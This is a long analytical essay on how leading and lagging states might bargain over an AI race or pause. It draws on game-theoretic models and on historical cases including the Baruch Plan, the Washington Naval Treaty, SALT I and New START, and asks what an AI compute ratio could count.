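A follower that gets nothing may be hard to recruit to an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a choice between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. After a pause, one state still wins in the end, usually the leader.

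Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning if both pause, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Under Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the leader will pause if the follower does, almost regardless of how bad a catastrophe would be. But a follower that races while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 20% to about 53%, so it will pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 3.1 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At even odds, this threshold is about 1.6 for both states. A bigger lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. At intermediate levels of harm, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

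In the earlier examples, the follower would gladly sign an equal pact because it preserved a balance of power. This pause would still leave the follower likely to lose, so the follower would want something in return, such as shared technology.

### Cheating on the bargain

Stafford and Trager's basic model assumes that each state sees everything the other does. They relax this in two extensions.

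In the first case, the follower can do research in secret while still receiving the leader's older discoveries. It can't benefit from its secret discoveries without revealing them, and a failure would expose the research. Secret research is sometimes worthwhile anyway, and if the leader expects it, the leader won't share. But the deal survives if the breakthrough is many periods away, or if failures are likely or damaging. Even if secret research carried no risk of exposure, some followers would prefer to save the cost of research and take what the leader gives them.

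In the second extension, the follower can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader promises to share one older discovery at fixed intervals. This can work when discoveries are moderately frequent and moderately valuable, and the breakthrough is unlikely to come soon. But the size of the lead now drifts over time. After a run of bad luck, the leader may have nothing left to share, and the deal collapses because the follower can't distinguish bad luck from cheating.

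In each extension, only one state is unable to detect the other's cheating, so neither extension shows that a deal would survive if both could cheat undetected. Stafford and Trager argue that a leader can hide its discoveries only by not making money from them, but they accept that in practice some ability to detect large-scale cheating will often be necessary. Their argument is less reassuring for AI, because a company can keep a model private and still use it to speed up its own research.

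### Knowing where a rival stands

A leading state can judge what to offer only if it has some idea of how far ahead it is. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study how such knowledge affects a race without an agreement. In their model, each state has a fixed capability and decides how much performance to give up for safety. A state with a safety level of 0.7 loses 0.7 in performance, and if it wins, it has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that hits everyone. The result also depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small performance advantage wins it.

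In the extreme case, the better performer always wins and both states know the gap. The leader's safety level is then the gap divided by the hostility between them, up to a maximum of 1. With hostility at 0.9, a leader ahead by 0.9 takes no risks. At a gap of 0.45 the chance of disaster is 50%, and at 0.09 it is 90%.

When states publish their capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, but those that find they are close cut corners on safety. In simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, openness is safer than secrecy in less decisive races and more dangerous in highly decisive ones. They expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. For instance, physicists published important results on nuclear fission until about 1940, and the United States later pushed ahead once it was confident that a bomb would work. If AI follows this pattern, it would be safest for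 states to exchange the information needed for a sharing deal early.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases illustrate their theory but don't test it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officials believed they were far behind and rushed to build their own, though by 1961 they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The researchers classify this as a dangerous race in which capabilities were secret and the supposed gap was large. They classify the space race as a dangerous race in which capabilities were public and the gap was small, since the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik. But both races involved the same rivals in the same years, so it is hard to separate the effect of information from that of other factors.

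*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which half of a sample of firms learned how many of their competitors had adopted AI and robotics. Most firms had underestimated the number. Learning it made firms plan to use more robots but had no significant effect on their plans for AI. This is weak evidence about states, because they would be racing to invent a technology rather than to adopt one.

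A large gap does not always make a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues report an earlier model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap reduces the risk when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) similarly finds that if a follower is only moderately hostile or not very capable, it avoids a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

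### From discoveries to months and chips

The numbers in Stafford and Trager's table count discoveries, not months, so a gap of two means two discoveries. Stafford and Trager leave open how to measure a discovery. They suggest that the leader could share all its research up to a certain date, or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule. Rendall and colleagues warn that rivals may disagree about who is ahead, so a date would be easier to agree on than milestones. But if the leader's progress sped up, a fixed delay in months would mean a growing gap in capability.

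Two followers that are equally far behind can also pose very different threats. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes how many months a follower is behind from how long it would take to catch up if the leader stopped. In his illustrative model, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from ideas leaked from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. Another follower, also six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and doesn't need leaks, so it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from a secret programme would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the first.

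Stafford and Trager assume that both states have the same constant chance of a discovery. But a follower with far fewer chips would be a weaker threat than its distance behind the leader suggests, so the leader would have less reason to share with it. Growing compute could later reverse this. In Gan's model, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 months after two years of a mutual pause, even though the capability gap stays the same.

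Sharing knowledge could also strengthen the threat that the leader made the deal to avoid. In Stafford and Trager's model, a follower that receives an older discovery is no faster at finding the next one. Receiving an AI system that can do research would make the follower faster, so a deal that kept it the same number of discoveries behind could still shorten the time it needed to catch up.

Leaks weaken the follower's reason to accept the bargain. Gan calculates, from assumptions rather than measurements, that leaks supply 81% of the follower's initial progress. If this is even roughly right, the follower already gets many of the leader's older discoveries without a bargain and has little reason to give up its own research for them. The leader would need better security, or export controls it could relax, to have much to offer.

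The model also has only two states. A leader facing several capable followers would have to satisfy each of them, and an offer that suited one three months behind might not suit another two years behind. Any follower could also share the technology it received with others. Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors to make a pause harder to sustain, but they too model only two.

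## Which side gives up its advantage first: the Baruch Plan

A technology-sharing bargain lets the leader stay ahead. An agreement to end the lead requires one side to go first, because two states can't hand everything over at the same moment. That side may end up worse off than before if the other then doesn't do its part. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to solve this problem in 1946, when the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up.

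### The American plan

In December 1945 the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it a month later. The State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare an American proposal, and the committee appointed five consultants led by David Lilienthal. The result is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the consultants Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) did not think inspectors alone could police national atomic industries. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could still do research and produce power under its licence. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that if one country seized those on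 its soil, the others could respond by using the plants on theirs.

Barnard and colleagues wrote that the order of the steps "may be decisive for the acceptability" of international control, but they left most of that order to negotiation. They insisted only that the Authority first survey and control raw materials. The United States would release its knowledge gradually: some theory during the talks, more science once the Authority existed, industrial methods when the Authority began running plants, and the design of the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first release might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year out of five.

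The report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. Barnard and colleagues also reassured readers that if the plan broke down halfway, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", because it would still have plants on its soil. The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read this reassurance.

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. His speech of 14 June 1946, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Each of the five great powers could veto UN Security Council action, but Baruch wanted no veto over these punishments. He argued that speed was essential because a country that seized an Authority plant might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making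 bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the control system was working.

### The Soviet plan reversed the order

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons. Members would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect. Compliance checks would come later, each state would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would stay. Only the United States had bombs, so it would have disarmed first in return for a promise of later controls. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), cabled that the proposal was "thoroughly disingenuous" and that it obscured the basic issue of inspection.

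Baruch's version left each side with something very different at each step.

| Step in the American plan | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Shares some theory; keeps its bombs, plants and know-how, and can go on making bombs | Learns some theory; keeps its sites and progress secret |
| The Authority surveys and controls raw materials | Places its uranium under control too, but keeps its bombs and plants | Opens its territory and loses independent control of the uranium its bomb programme needs |
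| The Authority takes over dangerous plants | Hands over its plants, which remain on American soil, and shares industrial methods | May host plants that the Authority runs |
| Controls are fully effective | Stops making bombs and disposes of its stockpile | Has no bomb and no lawful way to build one |

In practice the Soviet bomb programme would have had to stop at the second step, while American factories could continue until the fourth. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the plan let the United States go on making bombs for most of the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's own secretary of commerce, had the same objection. He thought the Soviet Union's only two cards were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and complained that "we are in effect asking her to reveal her only two cards immediately".

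Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this a hidden American veto in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the period for lessons about AI. The United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then abandoned the process without losing much. Openness also carried some risk for the Americans. They had only about seven bombs in January 1946, when one military plan assumed 196, and they were secretly trying to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. A rival that learned either fact would have had less reason to fear the American lead, or more reason to hurry.

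### The vote and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union made some concessions on inspection, so Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* is a little unfair to the Soviet delegation when it says that neither side "budged an inch" in the six months after Baruch's speech. Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. Gromyko later accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. But the Soviet Union still wanted the ban first and its veto over punishment.

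On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report containing the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, a New York Herald Tribune report, Kihss (1946) called the veto over punishments the only major point of disagreement. On that reading, only one clause stood in the way of international control of the bomb. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and in March 1947 the Council only asked for a second report.

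The historian David Holloway, in his Wilson Center commentary on the cables, gives little support to the idea that the two sides nearly reached an agreement. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Holloway thinks Stalin's close attention to the talks doesn't show that he considered an agreement possible or even desirable, since a reasoned counterproposal also helped to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Gromyko was an interested party recalling distant events, but his account is consistent with the Soviet bomb programme, which continued throughout the negotiations and led to a first test in August 1949.

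### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The order of concessions explains why neither government could accept the other's plan, but it may not explain why they didn't find a third plan. In December 1945 the State Department had drafted a looser scheme in which later stages could begin before earlier ones were complete. When the secretary of state left key passages on stages out of the version he presented in Moscow, Truman was angry and had them put back. A better order might still have failed, because Stalin opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil under any schedule.

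Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a simpler explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues, which is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will never find such proposals fair. On paper, though, the plan ended with no country owning a bomb or the means of making one. The United States would be dominant only during the transition, but the Soviet Union had to trust that the transition would end.

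The veto got most of the attention, probably more than it deserved. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond with force whether or not the Security Council approved. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suspect that Baruch had oversold the issue to the American public and could no longer back down. The veto still mattered to a government that expected to be outvoted. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that any controlling body would probably be American in practice, and a vote of ten to none would have given him little reason to change his mind. But conceding the veto would not have resolved the disputes over inspectors and the American stockpile.

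The two sides also had very different ideas of how long the American lead would last. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. In 1944 two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated that other countries could do it in four. Truman listened to Groves, but the Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. Stalin thought he could catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist, passed him secrets from the American project, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translated American report on how the bomb was made. American leaders who accepted Groves's estimate thought they could wait for better terms, while Stalin needed only a few years to get a bomb of his own.

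American support for international control fell sharply after the press revealed a Soviet spy ring in February 1946, though historians disagree about how much this changed policy.

Domestic politics helps explain why the American terms hardened. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson–Lilienthal report. Congress was also fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the atomic industry at home, which pushed Republicans towards the military's side on international control. This made a compromise less likely, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have made the talks succeed.

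They also doubt that either government was negotiating sincerely by the end. In their account, both were negotiating for propaganda by mid-1946, and Baruch's team preferred no deal to a larger concession because it expected American dominance to last for decades. *The Baruch Plan*, a 1972 House Foreign Affairs Committee study, calls the plan "an early, serious attempt". That description fits Lilienthal's group of consultants, who seem to have believed in their plan, better than it fits the negotiators. The United States then offered a version of that plan, and gave up little by proposing it.

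Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement. The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position in the world, for example, or the two powers might have had parity in both nuclear and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. They warn that this is a single case and that historians know much more about the American side. The case is good evidence of how governments reason about giving up a monopoly, but poor evidence of how often such negotiations fail.

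### A promise to give up the lead later

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have weakened itself in return for a promise that the United States would give up its bombs later. By the time it had to give them up, the United States would have known more about its rival and had less to fear from it, so it would have had less reason to keep its word. The technology-sharing bargain in Stafford and Trager's model avoids this problem because the follower can always threaten to resume the race. The Baruch Plan would have removed most of the Soviet Union's ability to make that threat early on.

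Aarne and Petrie's model can show how much trust this takes. As before, winning is worth 1.5, an equal pact is worth 1, and losing is worth 0. With a 30% chance of catastrophe, both states prefer the pact to racing. The chances of winning after a betrayal are invented to illustrate the problem.

| Who goes first | Chance of winning before the pact | Chance of winning if betrayed | Trust needed to go first |
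|---|---|---|---|
| Distant follower | 20% | 10% | 12% |
| Follower that expects to draw level | 50% | 10% | 47% |
| Leader | 80% | 50% | 66% |

The last column shows how likely the other side must be to keep its promise for going first to beat racing. If both governments agree that the follower is far behind, the follower should go first, because it has little to lose. The American sequence made some sense if Groves was right. But a follower that expects to catch up soon needs about four times as much trust, and if Gromyko was right, Stalin had almost none. Wallace conceded in his letter to Truman that Moscow might prefer to stall until it reached atomic equality, as Papers Past's *Wallace Again* records.

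An AI pause that took effect today would raise the same problem. The leading state could keep using its strongest models, while the follower would stop some months behind. If the follower also had to declare its data centres and chips at the start, it would give up information it could never take back. In return, the leader might promise to share its models or to let the follower catch up before anyone resumed training. Such a promise would be hard to believe from the United States, whose president insists that it is leading China and "will continue to do so" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

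The follower could answer as Gromyko did and demand that the leader delete its best models first. The leader would then lose its advantage before it knew whether the follower had stopped, and the follower would struggle to confirm that no copies remained. Proposals for a joint international AI project revive the idea of the Authority, and states would also have to agree on who hands over what first.

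Timing makes agreement harder, because a leader gains most from a freeze just before its rival catches up, when the rival has least reason to accept one. In one respect, a freeze may be easier to agree on for AI than for the bomb. A freeze in 1946 would have left only one side with atomic weapons, whereas American and Chinese companies already have broadly similar models. A follower loses less by stopping a few months behind, unless it believes the next few months will be decisive. However, Zaidi and Dafoe note that more nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can retaliate after any attack, and they see no such plateau for AI. A follower would therefore find it harder to decide that it had enough to stop safely.

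Waiting for parity would make it matter less who goes first. But the leader would have to let its rival catch up, and both would keep building more powerful systems in the meantime.

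## Ratios and equal ceilings between rivals

Rivals can reach an agreement while one of them is ahead and write the gap into the treaty as a number. A ratio lets one state keep more than another, an equal ceiling gives both the same maximum, and a freeze holds each state at what it already has. The choice matters most if power later shifts, because the number in the treaty stays the same.

### The Washington ratio

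In November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a naval conference in Washington by proposing that the main naval powers stop building battleships for ten years and scrap dozens of existing and half-built ones. Five powers signed the resulting treaty in February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of each navy's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers).

| Country | Capital ships allowed (tons) | Share in the ratio |
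|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.75 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.75 |

Historians usually quote the ratio in this form, although the French and Italian tonnages work out at 1.67.

Hughes wanted each navy's share to match its existing strength, but the Americans and Japanese measured strength differently. The Americans included unfinished ships in proportion to the work already done, which put Japan at about 60% of the American level. The Japanese disputed this method and claimed 70%.

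The ten points mattered because Japanese planners believed an attacking fleet had to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. By that rule, the American navy would be too weak to attack if Japan had 70% of its strength, since it would be only 1.43 times as strong, but strong enough if Japan had 60%, since it would be 1.67 times as strong.

Hughes knew how far Japan would retreat, because an American codebreaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation. On 28 November Tokyo told the delegates to fall back to 65% if they had to. As a last resort they could accept 60%, but then they should try to stop the United States from strengthening its defences in the Pacific. Knowing Japan's limit, Hughes held out for 60%, and Japan accepted in December.

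The codebreaking may have mattered less than this suggests. Japan got the condition in the telegram, and it kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, also didn't think Japan could afford a building race with the United States, and feared it would end up with less than 60% after one. He might well have settled for the same figure even if Hughes had been unable to read his instructions.

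Japan could accept 60% largely because the treaty also restricted Pacific defences. It barred the United States from building new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines and Guam, and Britain from doing so in Hong Kong. Japan accepted the same limit in Taiwan and several island groups, while Hawaii and Singapore were exempt. An American fleet heading for Japan would therefore have had to fight thousands of miles from its nearest strong base. The United States would probably also have kept some ships in the Atlantic. If it had kept a third of its fleet there, the ratio in the Pacific would have been 6.7 to 6.

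### Cruisers and Japan's exit

The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it didn't limit how many a navy could build. *Arms Control* (Edelman, 2021), written for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, describes how competition moved into the kinds of ship the treaty left out. Navies built cruisers up to the permitted size, and a conference in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States couldn't agree on how many each should have.

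In 1930 another treaty, signed in London, extended the limits to smaller ships. Japan got about 60% of the American level in heavy cruisers, 70% in light cruisers and destroyers, and parity in submarines. These terms were better than those of 1922, but many Japanese officers were furious that the ratio had survived. Later that year an ultranationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed the treaty through.

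In 1934 Japan asked for the same upper limit on all three leading navies. Britain and the United States refused. Both had to cover more than one ocean, so a Japanese navy of equal size would have been stronger than theirs in the western Pacific. That December Japan gave notice that it was ending the Washington treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936.

The ratio had limited Japan, but it had also restrained a rival with a much larger economy, and the race that followed went badly for Japan. The United States had never built up to its treaty limits, which Edelman thinks undermined the balance in Asia, but in 1940 it began building far beyond them. In 1941 Japanese naval planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of the size of the American fleet to about 30% by 1944, which gave Japan a reason to fight early.

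Rivalry over China also contributed to the collapse. The powers had signed the naval treaty alongside an agreement not to compete for control of China, but Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. Edelman concludes that arms limits fail unless states settle the political quarrel behind them. The ratio still held for more than a decade, and navies could check one another's battleships without inspectors because such large ships took years to build in plain sight.

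### SALT I and the return to equal numbers

In 1972 the United States accepted a lower limit than the Soviet Union on launchers for long-range nuclear missiles. The limits were part of a five-year agreement that froze the number of launchers. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced this agreement and a treaty on missile defences.

| Launchers allowed | United States | Soviet Union |
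|---|---|---|
| On land | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| On submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |

Each side had to retire older launchers to reach its submarine maximum, so the real totals were about 1,710 and 2,360. The United States had stopped adding land-based launchers in 1967, while the Soviet Union was still building them quickly. A freeze therefore stopped a Soviet build-up and required the Americans to give up little.

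The agreement also left out most of the United States' advantages. The United States had about three times as many heavy bombers as the Soviet Union, and aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. It was also ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, each aimed at a different target. A Minuteman III missile carried three warheads but counted as one launcher. Although the Soviet Union had more launchers, the United States had more than twice as many strategic warheads.

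Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, calls the failure to limit multiple warheads one of the most glaring lapses in the history of arms control, because the launcher limits did little to stop a massive growth in warheads. The Soviet Union soon had multiple-warhead technology too, and its larger missiles could carry more warheads. START and New START later dealt with the problem by counting warheads as well as launchers.

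Many American senators disliked the unequal numbers, regardless of what the limits did not cover. Led by Henry Jackson, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The reaction resembled Japan's in 1930. Critics in both countries could attack an inferior number more easily than the government could explain what it had received in return.

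At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Gerald Ford and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings. Each side could have up to 2,400 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. Brezhnev dropped his demand to count American aircraft in Europe. The two sides could agree on equal ceilings partly because the numbers were high. The Soviet Union would have had to give up some older launchers, but the United States was below the overall ceiling and could continue most of its plans. The two sides used the same framework for the 1979 SALT II treaty, which the Senate never ratified.

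### Limits as a way to gain an advantage

Governments can use these bargains to compete as well as to cooperate. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three aims. Some officials want disarmament for its own sake. Others want stability, which they seek by limiting weapons that tempt a state to strike first. The rest want an advantage over a rival they consider dangerous. They can seek stricter limits for the rival, or propose equal limits on a weapon that the rival is better at building. They may also use an agreement to slow a race until conditions favour them, or to shift the competition from numbers to quality.

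Maurer's main case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the half of SALT I that limited missile defences. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, thought that American electronics would eventually let the United States build far better defences than the Soviet Union could, and they wanted a system with twelve sites. But in August 1969 the Senate split evenly on the first stage, and only the vice president's vote saved it. Laird and Packard then supported strict limits, because they didn't want the Soviet Union to build a system that Congress wouldn't let them match.

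When Congress seemed willing to pay for more missile defense sites, American negotiators changed their position and in 1971 asked for four sites for every Soviet one. They later came down to two for one, but the Soviets insisted on equality. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that they could not negotiate anything else, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gave each side two sites. Kissinger had told Nixon in 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

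Maurer gives several reasons why a state might sign an agreement that gives its rival an advantage. Its government may misjudge the terms, or a weak leader may need an agreement to show voters. More usefully for a negotiator, each side can gain a different advantage. Maurer's example is the Washington treaty, which gave the United States more battleships and Japan safer home waters. The two sides can also disagree about the future, so that each expects the same limit to favour it.

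A bargain tends to last longer when each side gains a different kind of advantage. Japan could check that nobody was fortifying Guam, and it benefited from this every year. A bargain based on conflicting forecasts lasts only until one side sees that its forecast was wrong, or that waiting has given it the advantage it expected. American supporters of missile defence had treated the ABM Treaty as temporary from the start, and the United States left it in 2002.

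Sceptics argue that negotiations merely confirm the existing balance, and the cases partly support them. Hughes's ratio followed existing strength, and SALT I was largely a freeze. But the Pacific bases clause changed what the two navies could do, and the ABM Treaty stopped systems that officials on at least one side wanted to build.

### New START and its expiry

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, set equal limits of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. Equality was fairly easy to agree on because the two arsenals were already similar. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so, as Edelman points out, both sides could have more than 1,550 warheads.

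The United States and Russia extended New START in 2021. Russia suspended its part in inspections and data exchanges in 2023, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year after the treaty expired. The White House press secretary said this sounded "pretty good", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, records that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal US answer to the offer. President Trump called for a new and better treaty instead.

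A week later, Russia's foreign minister said his country would keep to the old limits as long as it saw the United States doing the same, according to AP's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period has passed, and neither country is under a binding limit.

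On 19 November Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration set no timetable and didn't mention negotiations on cuts, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In early December the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) noted that the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China.

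### Why China refuses

American officials say that a new treaty must include China, whose arsenal is growing quickly. China answers that it is too far behind. In February a foreign ministry spokesman said it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage, as quoted in The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. In October another spokesperson said it was also not possible, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik.

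How far China lags depends on what is counted. The table combines Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates, as reported by the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, with figures collected by Lewis (2026) in *The 700 Club*.

| What is counted | United States | Russia | China | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All warheads, including retired ones (January 2026) | 5,042 | 5,420 | about 620 | 12% |
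| Warheads in military stockpiles | 3,748 (2023) | about 4,600 | more than 600 | 16% |
| Deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers | 659 (2022) | 540 (2022) | about 492 (2025) | 75% |

China is far behind in warheads but not in the missiles and bombers that carry them. Lewis therefore suggests that all three countries promise to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers. None of them would have to cut anything, and China would have only about 642 even if it loaded all of its missile silos. The missiles and bombers could be counted by satellite, so China wouldn't have to admit inspectors.

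Lewis accepts that his ceiling wouldn't stop China from moving towards parity. China could add about 200 missiles and bombers and the United States about 40, and either could put more warheads on each missile. SALT I had the same weakness. He defends the idea as a way to gain time for talks before the arms race speeds up, which seems reasonable for a limit that requires so little.

Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News before the summit that China would stop building weapons if the United States cut 2,000 of its own. Such a cut would leave the United States with about 1,750 warheads, nearly three times as many as China. If Trump described the offer correctly, China would accept a smaller arsenal than its rival's in return for deep American cuts. No Chinese official has confirmed the offer. Xi's statement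 in Shenzhen left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, but that omission is weak evidence of a new policy.

China's refusal may also be a bargaining position. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that governments must weigh the shared benefits of a deal against getting the best terms for themselves, and that looking eager encourages the other side to demand more. China also has complaints beyond the size of the arsenals. It declined to continue nuclear talks with the United States after a meeting in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

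### What each kind of limit means for the smaller power

A freeze favours whoever is ahead in the thing it limits. If the United States, Russia and China froze their warhead stockpiles today, China would stay at about a sixth of the American level. The Arms Control Association wants a freeze among these three countries, Britain and France to create better conditions for negotiating cuts. China would have reason to worry that the cuts might never come, much as the Soviet Union did in 1946.

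An equal ceiling lets the smaller power catch up, but the states have to agree on how high to set it. A ceiling of 1,000 warheads would require the United States to remove about 2,750 from its stockpile and let China add about 400. As Lewis says, the two big powers won't come down to the level China is building towards. A ceiling near the present American level would require no American cuts and let China expand its stockpile to six times its present size. Equal limits can also require very unequal cuts, as they did when the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-based intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

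A ratio can set the weaker state's limit anywhere between a freeze and equality, but it makes that state's inferior position explicit. Its practical effect depends on what is counted. Applying the Washington Naval Treaty's ratio of 5 to 3 to warheads would allow China about 2,250, nearly four times its present stockpile. If the ratio covered missiles and bombers instead, and the United States were limited to 700, China would be allowed 420 and would have to give some up.

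A smaller power should therefore prefer a ratio if it expects to fall further behind, as Katō did, and an equal ceiling if it expects to catch up. China is on course for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Lewis, so it has little reason to accept a ratio based on its strength in 2026. The larger power should prefer the opposite in each case. The two can still agree if their forecasts differ, or if the smaller power gets something else it values, as Japan did in the Pacific.

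### What a ratio in AI would count

The size of the American lead over China in AI also depends on what is measured. The lead is a matter of months in models, but about five to one in large computing clusters and at least 25 to one in chip production. If negotiators based a ratio on existing strength, China would want to count models and the United States would want to count chips.

Only the chips suit a ratio, which needs a unit that means the same thing in both countries and can be added up. Advanced chips come from a few factories and have known processing speeds, so analysts can count them and convert different chip models into a common measure, as Hughes's experts did when they added up ships by the ton. The count would still be rough, because companies can hide smaller sites or rent chips abroad.

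AI capability has no unit that a treaty could use to set ratios between states. A model that scores 60% on a test isn't three-fifths as capable as one that scores 100%, and better tools or instructions can improve a model after it is tested. Copying a model also costs almost nothing, whereas a navy that wanted a second battleship had to build it. Governments could perhaps agree that nobody should build a system with a particular dangerous ability, but they couldn't limit one state to three-fifths of that ability.

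Compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability, as launchers were for warheads, because algorithms would keep improving under a ratio, as they would under the training cap that Finke considers. If efficiency tripled every year, a fixed allowance of compute would achieve after two years what would have taken nine times as much at the start. Under a 5 to 3 ratio, a follower whose algorithms were two-thirds more efficient than the leader's would catch up without breaking the agreement. Companies would also put more effort into whatever remained unlimited, as navies did with cruisers.

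By Maurer's reasoning, an equal limit on compute would suit China, because it would restrict the resource the United States has most of and shift the contest towards efficiency, which Chinese companies have had to become good at. A five-to-one ratio could protect the American lead, but it would be far more lopsided than the five-to-three ratio that Japan came to reject. China would presumably want a large concession in return, and it might still refuse if it expected its chip production to grow.

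## Two classes of member in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 allows five members to keep nuclear weapons and bars all the others from having them. The five are the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, the only states that had built and exploded a nuclear device before the treaty's cutoff date of 1 January 1967. A state that tests a device later cannot join that group. About 190 states have joined the treaty anyway. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan have never joined, and North Korea has left.

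President Kennedy believed that up to 20 nations might one day build nuclear weapons, according to *Review of The Hegemon’s Tool Kit*. More than 30 have explored doing so, but only nine have nuclear weapons today.

### What the following states added

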